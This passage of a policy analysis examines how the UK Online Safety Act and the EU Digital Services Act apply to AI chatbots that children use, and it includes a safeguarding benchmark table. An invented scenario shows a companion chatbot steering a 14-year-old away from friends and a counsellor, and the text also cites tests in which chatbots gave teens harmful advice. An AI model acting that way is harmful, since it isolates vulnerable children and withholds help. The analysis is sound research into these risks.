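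Viscount Colville of Culross cited the test in Parliament and attributed it to the Online Safety Act Network, according to Parallel Parliament, but the timings he gave match CCDH's. The researchers set out to obtain harmful replies with prepared prompts, so the 53% does not estimate how often an ordinary child would receive one. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* notes that the chatbot also frequently gave helpful information, such as a crisis hotline. Still, many of the harmful replies fit the British classes well. A moderator could recognise instructions for self-injury from one message alone.

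An invented conversation shows where treating chatbot output as content fails. Sam, 14, tells a companion chatbot that his friends went to the cinema without him. The chatbot replies that this must hurt and that he can talk to it whenever he likes. A week later he says he is sleeping badly and might miss football, and it answers that he deserves a rest and that they could chat instead. In the third week his mother suggests the school counsellor. The chatbot tells him it is his choice, and that some people find it easier to open up to someone who already knows them. By the fourth week Sam has stopped eating lunch with his class, and the chatbot says he will always have a friend here.

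None of these replies encourages self-harm, abuses anyone or promotes despair, and the first seems kind. Together, however, they have made it easier for Sam to avoid nearly everyone who might help him. The chatbot has also failed to respond to his poor sleep and his withdrawal from friends, which might have worried a teacher who heard about both.

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested this second failure in nine scenarios, which three community mental health support workers helped to design. The scenarios covered depression, psychosis and domestic abuse, each at three levels of severity. Each scenario added five signs of distress to the same script of 21 user messages about everyday tasks, such as cooking or replying to a friend. In one version the user mentioned all five signs in the last message, and in the other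 the user mentioned them one at a time, in every fifth message from the first to the last.

The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models in June and July 2026, including a control version without signs of distress. They rated the final reply in each conversation on a five-step scale, from not acknowledging the distress to putting the user's safety before the task. Two of the support workers had independently decided how strong a response each scenario needed. When the two disagreed, the researchers used the lower standard.

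| Model | Met the standard when the signs came together | Met the standard when the signs were spread out | Suggested at least some support when the signs were spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

All six models responded more weakly when the signs were spread out, but only one support worker accepted a weaker response, and only in one scenario. A very low score does not always mean that a model suggested no support, as the last column shows. GPT-5.5 usually suggested some, but less firmly than the workers wanted.

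Another Claude model graded the replies and might have favoured the two Claude models, although a researcher who separately scored 80 replies agreed closely with its grades. The researchers tested the models without the instructions, memory and extra safety filters that a consumer app may add. The script imitates a young person's informal style, but no child took part, and its 21 messages make a much shorter conversation than Sam's month of messages. The *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* from Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, also warns that safeguards can weaken during long interactions. The test shows that a model can respond well to distress expressed in one message but miss the same distress when it is expressed across five, though it doesn't show how often replies like Sam's lead children to withdraw from other people.

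Content rules do little to address a chatbot's failure to respond to a warning sign. If a chatbot helps a boy word a text message but ignores his third mention of sleeplessness, the fault is an omission, and the reply contains no harmful material to classify.

The Online Safety Act's definition of harm extends beyond single messages. Under section 234(4), it includes cumulative harm, which can arise when someone repeatedly encounters content, or encounters one kind in combination with another. The children's risk assessment must also cover how a service's features affect risk, including features that increase how much children use it. English law already recognises harm from patterns of behaviour in the offence of coercive control, which, as Peart and colleagues point out, requires the behaviour to be repeated or continuous.

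In its Children's Register, Ofcom reads the provision on cumulative harm fairly narrowly. Its examples are a child who repeatedly encounters primary priority, priority or non-designated content, and a child who encounters such content alongside something that increases its effect. On this reading, at least some of the content must already belong to a harmful class, and nothing the chatbot wrote to Sam does.

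A broader argument relies on the category of non-designated content, which is any kind of content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. Harm includes cumulative harm, so a kind of message that does damage only when repeated over a month could qualify. A provider could then have to protect children from, for example, repeated replies that steer them away from other people, and it would have to examine whole conversations to find them.

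The relevant kind of content is hard to define. "You can talk to me whenever you like" is not harmful content in any ordinary sense, and the message might have done Sam some good if he had gone to football and seen the counsellor.

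## Chatbots as user-to-user or search services under the UK Online Safety Act

A provider whose chatbot slowly isolates a boy like Sam has duties under the Online Safety Act only if the Act covers its service. Apart from the rule on published pornography, the Act covers only services where users can encounter one another's content and services that let them search. A private conversation with a chatbot does not by itself meet either condition.

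### The two definitions

Section 3 of the Act defines a user-to-user service as an internet service on which one user may encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared there. A service qualifies if it has a function that allows such sharing, even if nobody uses the function or very little of the service's content comes from users. The Act defines "content" broadly to include private messages, speech, pictures and data.

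A search service is an internet service that is, or includes, a search engine. Under section 229, a function can count as a search engine even if it searches only some websites or databases, but not if it searches just one. An online shoe shop with a search box for its own stock is therefore not a search service.

A user-to-user service must try to prevent children from encountering the most harmful legal material, whereas a search service need only minimise the risk that they encounter it. The weaker duty suits a search engine, which lists pages other people wrote, better than it suits a chatbot, whose provider can filter the answers its own model writes.

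### How Ofcom applies the definitions

Neither definition mentions generative AI. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) explained how the regulator would apply them. Ofcom wrote it after the death of an American teenager who had developed a relationship with a chatbot, and after users of a chatbot platform had made "virtual clones" of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British teenagers who had died. According to the letter, a generative AI service is:

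- a user-to-user service if users can share the chatbot's output with other users, or if several users can talk to the chatbot in a group;
- a user-to-user service if users can create chatbots and offer them to others, in which case whatever those chatbots produce is user-generated content;
- a search service if it searches more than one website or database, whether it shows live results itself or alters the results of an existing search engine;
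- subject to the pornography rule in Part 5 if it can generate pornographic images, video or audio.

As an example of search, the letter describes a chatbot that answers a health question with live results from advice websites and patient forums.

A year after the letter, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said that ministers and Ofcom had given the committee conflicting evidence about whether the Act covered generative AI, according to Westminster Brief's *Online Safety*. In December 2025 Ofcom set out three conditions that together leave a chatbot outside the Act: it does not connect its user with anyone else, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

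The Act applies if any condition fails, but how much of it applies depends on which condition fails. A provider whose chatbot fails only the third condition must check users' ages under Part 5. It does not have to assess the risk that the chatbot will encourage self-harm, because that duty applies only to user-to-user and search services.

These are Ofcom's views, and only a court could settle what the Act's definitions mean. Companies still have good reason to follow its interpretation, since the regulator decides whom to investigate.

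### Classifying the five test products

The search assistant searches several websites when a child asks about the causes of the First World War, so it is a search service. The child's next question, about a quarrel at school, is harder to classify because the model may answer it without searching. The provider is still in scope, but a search service's duties concern "search content", meaning what a user encounters in or through search results. An answer the model composes unaided is arguably not a search result, and Ofcom's letter does not settle this. If it is not, the provider has duties about the history answer but not about the friendship advice in the same conversation.

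The character app is a user-to-user service because users write characters and publish them for others. Ofcom considers the characters' output user-generated, which brings the app's most intimate conversations under the duties to protect children. That is good for the child, but Ofcom's view is open to challenge because no other user can encounter a reply in a private chat.

The social network around the in-app character is plainly a user-to-user service, and Ofcom says the rules cover a chatbot that is part of such a service. But the character's private replies are probably not user-generated content, for the same reason as Maya's replies when the network runs her. A reply would become user-generated content if the child forwarded it to a friend, and Ofcom's letter suggests the same would apply to the character's replies if two friends brought it into a group chat.

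The talking toy also offers an internet service, because it connects to its model over the internet. It doesn't search anything or connect the child with other people, so the Act doesn't cover it. If the manufacturer let it look up animal facts on several websites, the toy would become part of a search service, even though it has no screen to show results. If an app let grandparents send recorded messages through the toy, the service would probably be user-to-user.

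The standalone chatbot is outside the Act as long as it cannot generate pornography, but its provider could bring it under the Act with a small update, as the table shows.

| Change to the standalone chatbot | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It looks up answers on several websites | Search service | It searches more than one website |
| It looks up answers in a single encyclopedia | Still outside | The Act excludes a search of one website or database |
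| Users can post its answers to a gallery on the provider's site | User-to-user service | Other users can encounter what one user shares |
| Two friends can join the same chat | User-to-user service | Each can encounter the other's messages |
| Users can copy an answer and paste it into another app | Probably still outside | The other person encounters it on the other app |
| It can generate pornographic images | Part 5 only | The provider publishes pornography |

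The effect of a share button is less clear than it appears in the table. Suppose a provider adds a gallery where users can post the chatbot's answers, and a 12-year-old who has never opened it talks to the chatbot every night. The provider now runs a user-to-user service and must assess the risks to children. But its duties to protect children from harmful content concern user-generated content that another user may encounter. An answer she could post but never does might count because she is able to share it, or might equally not count because nobody else can see it. On the second reading, the provider is regulated under the Act, but those duties do not cover most of her conversation.

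A company could also use the table to try to avoid the Act, by removing web search and sharing from a companion chatbot. A lonely child would still have much the same conversation, but any factual answer would be less likely to rest on a real source. Sharing has little to do with the risk that a child becomes dependent on a chatbot, though it does affect other risks, since a fake nude image does more damage once it spreads around a school.

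### Why Ofcom could investigate X but not standalone Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok was available as a standalone service and through an account on the social network X. In early January 2026, there were reports that people were using the X account to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026).

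X is a user-to-user service, and a picture that someone shares there is user-generated content whether a person or a model made it. Ofcom could therefore ask whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of sexual deepfakes spreading there. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) describes this as the focus of Ofcom's investigation.

Ofcom had also considered investigating xAI, but said on 3 February that the law limited what it could do about illegal images created by standalone chatbots. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, explains that xAI's provision of Grok had no user-to-user or search element. The lack of a search element is surprising, because xAI has advertised Grok's ability to search the web. The reason may be that the complaint concerned images, which came from the model, not from a search. If so,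 Ofcom's decision supports the narrow reading of search content, under which a chatbot's ability to search does not make everything it produces a search result.

Part 5 of the Act still required standalone Grok to have age checks if it could generate pornographic images. Those checks keep children from seeing the images but don't protect the people whose faces appear in them.

Treating X more strictly makes some sense, since an image posted there can reach a very large audience. That reason is weaker for images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal in the UK to make as well as to distribute. A regulator that can act only on distribution cannot intervene until someone has already committed the offence of making the image.

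The investigation may not clarify how the children's duties apply to AI output. In an October 2026 update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, Ofcom said it was making no findings at that point on X's duties to assess and reduce risks to children, though it might return to them. It continued to gather evidence on the remaining duties. Digital Policy Alert lists a notice of a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok, for which Ofcom's researchers will use Ofcom-managed accounts and devices.

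### Section 216A

In February 2026 the UK government promised to close the loophole and make "all AI chatbot providers" comply with the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, inserts a new section 216A into the Online Safety Act. The new section lets ministers impose duties on chatbot providers by regulations, but imposes none itself.

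The power applies to an "AI service", which means an internet service that can generate AI-generated content, or has a part that can, whatever proportion of its content that is. A service can qualify without offering search or letting users share content. All five test products qualify, and so does a plumber's website with a generative booking assistant. The definition is incomplete because section 216A leaves the meaning of "AI-generated" to the regulations, so a chatbot that picks from a list of prewritten replies might or might not qualify.

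Ministers may use the power only for, or in connection with, reducing the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. These are the crimes that the Online Safety Act treats as most serious. The second purpose matters when the output looks innocent, as when a fraudster asks a chatbot for a polite letter from a bank and no reader could tell from the letter alone that it was part of a crime.

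Within those purposes, regulations may require providers of AI services to:

- assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, with the accompanying duties on user reports, complaints, free expression and record-keeping;
- deal with fraudulent advertisements, whether or not AI made them;
- report AI-generated child sexual exploitation and abuse content;
- pay fees to Ofcom.

The regulations may also give Ofcom powers to demand information, impose fines and issue notices about terrorism and child abuse content. They may cover overseas providers whose services have links with the UK.

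AI services could face stricter rules than social networks in one respect. Some existing duties concern only priority illegal content, but section 216A allows ministers to extend similar duties to all illegal AI-generated content. This is arguably justified because a social network has to find illegal posts among millions written by other people, while an AI provider supplies the system that wrote the material.

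Ministers may amend any provision of the Online Safety Act that mentions a bot or an automated tool. They could therefore reverse the rule that leaves a network's own Maya outside user-generated content, at least for illegal output. They could also stop requiring proof of human intent for AI-generated content, as Lord Clement-Jones asked in March, though section 216A does not oblige them to. They may not amend section 234, whose definition of harm includes the cumulative harm that would be relevant to Sam.

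### The consultation

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) opened a consultation on the regulations on 8 December 2026, which closes on 26 January 2027. *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (DCMS, 2026) accepts the central criticism of the current law, that "two chatbots that pose a similar risk can have different protections in place". The department is asking which services the regulations should cover and what they should require of them. Its list includes chatbots, image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf.

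Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the government is asking how, rather than whether, to close the gap. It also reports a proposal for a new category of AI services under Ofcom. Section 216A would also have let ministers expand the existing definitions to cover chatbots. A new category seems better because it avoids classifying a chatbot's output as user-generated when no user wrote it, or as search results when nobody searched.

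It is uncertain how many chatbots the category will cover. In February the government referred to all providers, but DCMS now refers to bringing "more" chatbots under the Act. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that the proposals include code generators and that the consultation also concerns targeted exemptions. Exempting a plumber's booking assistant would do no harm, but exempting companies based on their size would be riskier, since a small company can run a companion chatbot that thousands of children use.

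Providers in scope would have to judge how likely their service is to generate illegal material and then make that less likely. The maximum fine would be the same as under the existing Act. Ministers must report on progress by 31 December 2026 unless they lay draft regulations before Parliament first. DCMS intends to lay the regulations in 2027, so ministers will almost certainly have to make the report.

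### Legal content that harms children

The new power in section 216A covers only content that amounts to an offence, and much of what harms children is legal. Suppose a standalone chatbot gives a 13-year-old girl instructions for living on 400 calories a day and hiding it from her parents. On a character app, such instructions could be primary priority content, which the provider must work to keep from children. The Act does not apply to them on the standalone chatbot, and regulations under section 216A would change this only if the instructions amounted to an offence, such as encouraging serious self-harm.

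The text of section 216A supports this reading. It lets ministers extend the illegal content duties of user-to-user services (sections 9 and 10) and search services (sections 26 and 27) to AI services. It omits the children's duties in sections 11 and 12 and their equivalents for search. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* calls the powers broad but describes the same two purposes, illegal content and priority offences.

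Ministers might be able to get round the limit by using section 216A, which lets them change the definition of a regulated user-to-user service to include AI services. The children's duties apply to user-to-user services that children are likely to use, so they might then apply automatically to a standalone chatbot. But any regulations must still serve one of the two purposes, and a provider could argue in court that a duty about lawful diet advice serves neither. Even if the provider lost, the duties would still concern user-generated content, which does not include a standalone chatbot's private replies. A new Act would be a much safer way for ministers to regulate those replies.

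The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, which became law on the same day, also lets the government require specified internet services to prevent or restrict children's access to the whole service or to particular features, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). The government plans to use its powers to stop sexual chatbot interactions with minors and to require breaks in use. Such rules could remove some of the most dangerous features, but they would not by themselves require a provider to check whether its homework helper gives starvation advice, because a restriction on access is not a general duty to assess risk.

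The girl is therefore likely to remain less protected on the standalone chatbot than on the character app after the reform. The law would protect her more if the chatbot encouraged her to kill herself, because encouraging suicide is a crime. But unless the regulations deal with intent, the provider could still argue that nobody intended what the model wrote.

### Is it now a crime to supply a harmful chatbot?

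Lawyers' accounts differ on what happened to Baroness Kidron's chatbot offence, which the Lords approved in March. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that the Act makes it an offence to develop or make available AI chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. Osborne Clarke does not include a chatbot offence in its list of the Act's new online offences, and concludes that the Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating AI services.

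The enacted provisions on AI services support Osborne Clarke's account. Section 248 creates the power to make regulations and section 249 requires the progress report, and neither makes it an offence to supply a chatbot. Clyde & Co also describes the power as an amendment to section 216, but the Act inserts a separate section 216A. The firm may have used the Lords' amended version of the bill, or it may have described the Act's actual offences too broadly. On this evidence, the offence that the Lords approved did not become law.

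The offences that Parliament did create can still apply to some AI products. According to Osborne Clarke, the Act now makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool for generating child sexual abuse images, or one for generating fake intimate images, such as a "nudification" tool. These offences might cover a chatbot adapted to produce such images, but they would not cover one that talks a child into self-harm, because they concern tools for making images.

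Section 250 also bears on Lord Davies's question about who would face punishment. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the scope of their authority, the company commits it too. The section applies to offences generally and has been in force since 29 June 2026. It makes it easier to convict a company whose managers knowingly supply an illegal image generator, but it does not help when no individual has committed a crime, which is the usual difficulty with chatbots.

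### Should ministers write the rules?

Section 216A gives ministers a Henry VIII power, which lets them amend an Act of Parliament by regulations. Both Houses must approve the regulations in draft but cannot normally amend them.

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) defends this arrangement on several grounds. AI services change quickly, and ministers did not want to wait for another suitable bill. Chatbots also work differently from search engines and social networks, so they may need tailored duties, and in March the government did not yet have the evidence to design them. The government also argues that the power is predictable because ministers can use it only for the two stated purposes and the duties will resemble existing ones.

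The point about evidence is a good reason to leave the details until later, but a weaker reason to leave out the main decisions. In the same memorandum, the government defended a different power, to make people who have been cruel to children notify the police of their details, by saying that the bill itself would settle who was in scope and what the regime was. For AI services, however, the regulations will determine which services the Act covers, what duties they have and what functions Ofcom gains, according to the memorandum. Parliament could have put a short duty to assess risk in the Act and left ministers to decide the exemptions.

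Some peers were unwilling to rely on the government's promises. Lord Clement-Jones wanted assurances about intent and control before he would support the power, and the enacted section permits but does not require what he asked for. The vote for Baroness Kidron's offence also suggests that many peers wanted a firm rule in the statute.

The lawyer Graham Smith has criticised the design of the Online Safety Act for years. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) expressly leaves aside the plan to bring AI services into scope, so it does not show that he opposes section 216A. Two of his general arguments are still relevant. He fears that the law will keep swinging between flexibility and prescription, and between delegation and control by the legislature. He also argues that the rule of law requires companies to be able to predict with reasonable certainty what they must do to comply.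 A provider reading section 216A today can tell that duties about illegal content are probably coming, but not whether its own product will be exempt.

Smith also warns against designing rules for giant social networks and then applying them to everyone. The government once estimated that the Act would cover 25,000 British providers, 80% of which had fewer than ten employees. The definition of an AI service could lead to the same mistake, because small websites can now easily add a generative assistant. The power to exempt services could prevent this, which is an advantage of regulations that ministers can adjust. Until a draft exists, it is harder to judge whether ministers will adjust them well.

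The government argued for the power mainly on grounds of speed, but that speed also has limits. Once Parliament approves the regulations, Ofcom may have to write and consult on guidance for a kind of service it has not regulated before. Smith quotes Ofcom's evidence to a Lords committee that its duties to consult, gather evidence and hear from companies restrict how quickly it can act. The original Act became law in October 2023, and Woodhouse (2026), in the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act*, expects it to be fully implemented by mid-2027.

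## Chatbots as platforms or search engines under the EU Digital Services Act

British ministers are consulting on how to bring standalone chatbots under the law, but the European Commission used an existing law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), to classify ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. The DSA became law in 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lawyers still disagree about whether a chatbot fits the Act's categories and how much of a child's conversation with ChatGPT the decision covers.

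### Information that a user provides

The DSA applies to intermediary services, which carry or store information for other people. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) divides them into three kinds. "Mere conduit" services transmit information, as an internet access provider does. Caching services store it briefly to speed up transmission. Hosting services store information "provided by, and at the request of, a recipient of the service", meaning a user.

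The categories are nested, and each level adds duties. Online platforms are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public, meaning a potentially unlimited number of people. Information shared in a group counts as public only if the service admits users automatically, without a person choosing whom to let in.

The Act separately defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites, or all those in one language, on any subject. The definition, which Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes in full, allows results "in any format". It does not specify whether a search engine is a conduit, a cache or a host.

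Users don't provide a chatbot's answers. If a girl asks a chatbot how to lose weight quickly, she provides only the question, and the model generates the answer, which is the part that may harm her. When she posts a photograph on a social network, by contrast, she provides the content and the network stores it for her.

*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) reports that Philipp Hacker and two co-authors made this objection in 2023. They also relied on a judgment about eBay, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a host can lose its legal protection if it stops being neutral, for example by promoting what users post. A chatbot company goes well beyond promotion, because its own model writes the text.

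### The argument that ChatGPT is a hybrid

Lorente and Gardhouse accept that a model's answers do not meet the definition of hosting. They argue that the Act covers ChatGPT anyway, as a hybrid of a search engine and an online platform:

1. The Act recognises only three kinds of intermediary service, so a search engine must be one of them. Hosting fits best, because search engines store users' queries to improve and personalise results.
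2. ChatGPT can search the web and summarise what it finds. Results may take any format, so it is a search engine.
3. ChatGPT stores the prompts that users type and the instructions they write for custom GPTs, which are personalised versions of the chatbot. Users provide both, so ChatGPT is a hosting service.
4. Users can publish custom GPTs for any registered user to find. To that extent ChatGPT is an online platform, although private prompts do not make it one.
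5. ChatGPT poses risks as serious as those of the largest search engines and platforms.
6. Once enough people in the EU use it, OpenAI should therefore have to assess the risks of both its search functions and its platform functions.

The second step is the best supported. The preamble to the AI Act, a separate 2024 EU law, states that a chatbot can provide a search engine "to the extent that" it searches, in principle, all websites. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) adds that the Commission put substance over form when it interpreted another DSA term, "provider", in its December 2025 decision to fine X. When that article appeared in February, no court had interpreted how the definition of a search engine applies to generative AI.

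Lorente and Gardhouse extend the second step to a version of ChatGPT with no web access, reasoning that it absorbed much of the internet during training and meets the same need for information. This is much less convincing, because a librarian who answers from memory also meets that need without searching the shelves. The preamble to the AI Act also weakens their argument, because it treats a chatbot as a search engine only to the extent that the chatbot searches.

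Joan Barata, a law professor in Porto, rejects the first step as it applies to ChatGPT. *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (Jahangir, 2025) quotes him as saying that ChatGPT does not seem to be a conduit, a cache or a host. He accepts that some of its features are search features, but wants to distinguish tools that help with a search from elaborate answers, even those that draw on a search.

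Marco Bassini of Tilburg University argues in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the law of intermediaries assumes a provider is neutral towards other people's content, whereas a chatbot creates most of its output. He concedes that a summary can be a search result. It is then hard to decide where summarising other people's material ends and writing new material begins. An answer to a child's question about the First World War might count as a summary, but advice about whether to forgive a friend is almost certainly new material.

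The fourth step has a gap because Lorente and Gardhouse stop quoting the definition of an online platform just before an exception, which Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions* reproduces. A service is not a platform if the feature that spreads information to the public is minor, cannot for technical reasons be used without the main service, and is not a way of avoiding the Act. The usual example is the comments section of an online newspaper. Custom GPTs do not work outside ChatGPT, so OpenAI could argue that they are a minor feature too. Whether that argument succeeds would depend partly on how many people use them, and Lorente and Gardhouse note that nobody outside the company knows.

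Some critics also thought the platform label would give OpenAI too much protection from liability. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that platform law protects companies from liability for what their users upload, and that applying it to a chatbot would imply that the model's output is someone else's material. This danger is probably smaller than it appears, because the DSA protects a host only for information that a user provided. A model's own answer should not be protected, whatever label the service has.

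### The Commission's decision

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", making it the first AI chatbot in the Act's strictest tier. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) describes it as the first AI chatbot to fall under the Act at all, but the Commission and OpenAI had treated it as an ordinary search engine since 2024.

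The strictest tier covers platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. OpenAI declared 159.1 million. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) compares this with 119 million for Microsoft's Bing and 364 million for Google Search.

The Commission stated that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and is therefore "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". The Commission used "hybrid" to mean a conversational system that also searches, which differs from the hybrid that Lorente and Gardhouse proposed. It did not classify ChatGPT as an online platform.

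OpenAI must comply with the additional duties within four months of notification, by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

### Whether the decision covers conversation

OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million is the number of people who use ChatGPT's search function. A child who talks to ChatGPT about her parents' divorce may never trigger a search, so it matters whether the designation covers the whole service.

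Stan cites a Politico report that the decision leaves conversations largely uncovered. The DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply when the user discusses whom to vote for. Bassini considers the question open, because the Commission counted the users of ChatGPT's search function but designated "ChatGPT" without qualification.

Article 34 requires a provider to assess risks from its service and from "related systems". In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) suggest that the chat function could be one of these systems, which would bring conversations into the assessment. They also describe a precedent for leaving conversations out, in which the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking component and not for its messaging service.

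The broader reading seems to fit ChatGPT better. The same model can summarise a web search and then advise on a quarrel in one conversation, drawing on the same earlier messages. OpenAI could hardly assess how the model treats a distressed child during searches without learning something about how it treats her at other times. A company could still argue for a narrower assessment, and only the Commission's supervision or a court case will settle the question.

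### Risk duties for the largest services

Once its service is designated, a provider must look for "systemic risks" that arise from the service's design, functioning or use. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and public security. They also include negative effects on minors and on users' physical and mental well-being.

Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* explains that OpenAI must carry out this assessment every year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The firm expects this to be demanding for an AI company, which changes its models often and has little guidance to follow. OpenAI must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, and pay for an independent audit each year. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

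These duties suit chatbots better than the UK's content duties in two respects. They extend beyond illegal material, so a plan for living on 400 calories a day is relevant even if supplying it was not an offence. They also concern the service as a whole, so the provider's duty to act does not depend on someone finding a harmful message. This matters in a case like Sam's, where the companion gradually drew him away from his friends without ever sending one. The Act's preamble mentions interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions, and PPC Land reports that in July 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings on addictive design against Instagram and Facebook.

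Designation may also help researchers. Peart and colleagues had to script their test conversations, but the DSA gives vetted researchers a right to request data from designated services to study systemic risks. Natali Helberger, a professor of information law in Amsterdam, told Jahangir that it is unclear how far this right extends and whether it could include training data. Giving researchers access to children's private conversations would raise confidentiality problems.

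The main weakness of these duties is that they depend on size. A search engine or platform with fewer than 45 million EU users does not have to assess systemic risks, even if its users are young or lonely. The companion service joi.com was far below this threshold when Ofcom began to investigate its provider. Enforcement is also slow. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it two years later for failing to assess risks properly.

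### Article 28 and chatbots built into platforms

The DSA's main duty to children is in Article 28, which requires providers of online platforms that minors can access to ensure "a high level of privacy, safety, and security of minors" on their service. The duty applies even to platforms with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Small companies, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, are exempt unless the Commission has designated their platform as very large.

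Article 28 applies only to online platforms because the Act adds duties by category of service. Slides by the European Commission present the rules on minors this way. All intermediaries must follow Article 14, which requires services aimed mainly at children to explain their terms in language children can understand. Online platforms must also follow Article 28, and the largest platforms and search engines must assess and reduce systemic risks. These tiers reflect a concern with how widely information spreads, which made sense when the danger to children came mostly from what other people published. A private conversation with a chatbot may greatly influence a child without spreading anything to the public.

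So ChatGPT, as a search engine, must soon assess its risks to minors but is not bound by Article 28, unless its custom GPTs also make it a platform. This matters for advertising, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in Europe in August 2026. Article 28 bans ads based on profiling when the provider is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. PPC Land lists this ban among the rules that apply on designation, but the text, which EdLaw reproduces, applies to online platforms. The ban clearly protects children on Reddit and Roblox, which the Commission designated as platforms on the same day. OpenAI has said that it will at first select ads by topic, general location and device, without personalisation.

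The Commission published guidelines on Article 28 on 14 July 2025, according to A&L Goodbody's *Protection of minors on online platforms*. The guidelines clarify what the article requires but create no new obligations, as 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025) explains. The Commission uses them as a reference when judging whether a platform complies.

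The European Commission (2025) had already written in the draft of the guidelines that AI chatbots and companions built into platforms might worsen existing risks and create new ones. It added that risks can come from a child's direct experience with the platform as well as from other users. The UK's definition of user-generated content leaves out the first of these sources.

In the final version, platforms should assess the risks of AI features such as chatbots before offering them to minors, according to Chambers' *EU’s digital shield*. Platforms should also switch off by default features that encourage excessive use, including push notifications and "streaks", which reward a user for returning every day. They should not expose minors to persuasive design aimed mainly at engagement. The European Audiovisual Observatory lists safeguards around integrated chatbots alongside these measures.

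The guidelines would require a social network to consider how the AI character Maya might affect a 13-year-old girl before making the character available to her. They would also discourage messages designed to bring her back after she stops chatting. But they are less precise about conversation than about buttons and notifications. A network can turn off a streak counter with one setting, whereas it would need to examine many conversations to discover that Maya makes girls feel guilty for leaving.

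### Classifying the five test products under the DSA

| Product | Likely category | Does Article 28 apply? | Systemic risk duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search assistant | Online search engine | No, unless users can also publish on it | If it has 45 million EU users |
| Standalone chatbot | None, or at most a hosting service | No | No |
| Character app | Online platform | Yes, unless the company is small | If it has 45 million EU users |
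| In-app character | Part of the social network, which is an online platform | Yes, in the Commission's view | If the network has 45 million EU users |
| Talking toy | None, or at most a hosting service | No | No |

A search assistant qualifies as a search engine under the Digital Services Act only if it can, in principle, search all websites. The UK test is easier to meet, since a chatbot that searches only three encyclopedias is a search service there but not in the EU.

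Under Lorente and Gardhouse's reasoning, the standalone chatbot and the toy could be hosting services, since they store what the child says. That classification would achieve little, because a host's main additional duty is to let people report illegal content it stores for users, and the content these products store for users is the child's own messages. LexisNexis' *Standalone AI chatbots in the UK and EU* (2025) describes chatbots outside platforms as being in a regulatory grey area.

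A standalone chatbot could become a platform if its provider added a public gallery of conversations. Adding a group chat for two friends would not make it a platform, although it would bring the chatbot under the UK Act. Lorente and Gardhouse think that links to shared conversations would not make it a platform either, as long as users cannot search for them or find them in a public feed.

The character app is a platform because users publish their characters to everyone. The Digital Services Act protects its private conversations more clearly than the UK Act does, because Article 28 requires safety "on their service", which should include a child's private chat with a published character. However, the exemption for small companies leaves a serious gap, because a few developers can run a character app on a rented model.

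The two systems differ most on the in-app character, because the EU guidelines, unlike the UK's content duties, apply to a chatbot built into a platform regardless of who controls it. The Commission told Jahangir in 2025 that a large language model could be in scope if a company integrated it into a designated service, and in January 2026 it opened an investigation into Grok on X. A network might still object that its character is in the app's private messaging. For instance, the Commission designated WhatsApp because of Channels, which broadcasts to followers, and a chatbot in private chats has little to do with broadcasting.

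### What the AI Act adds

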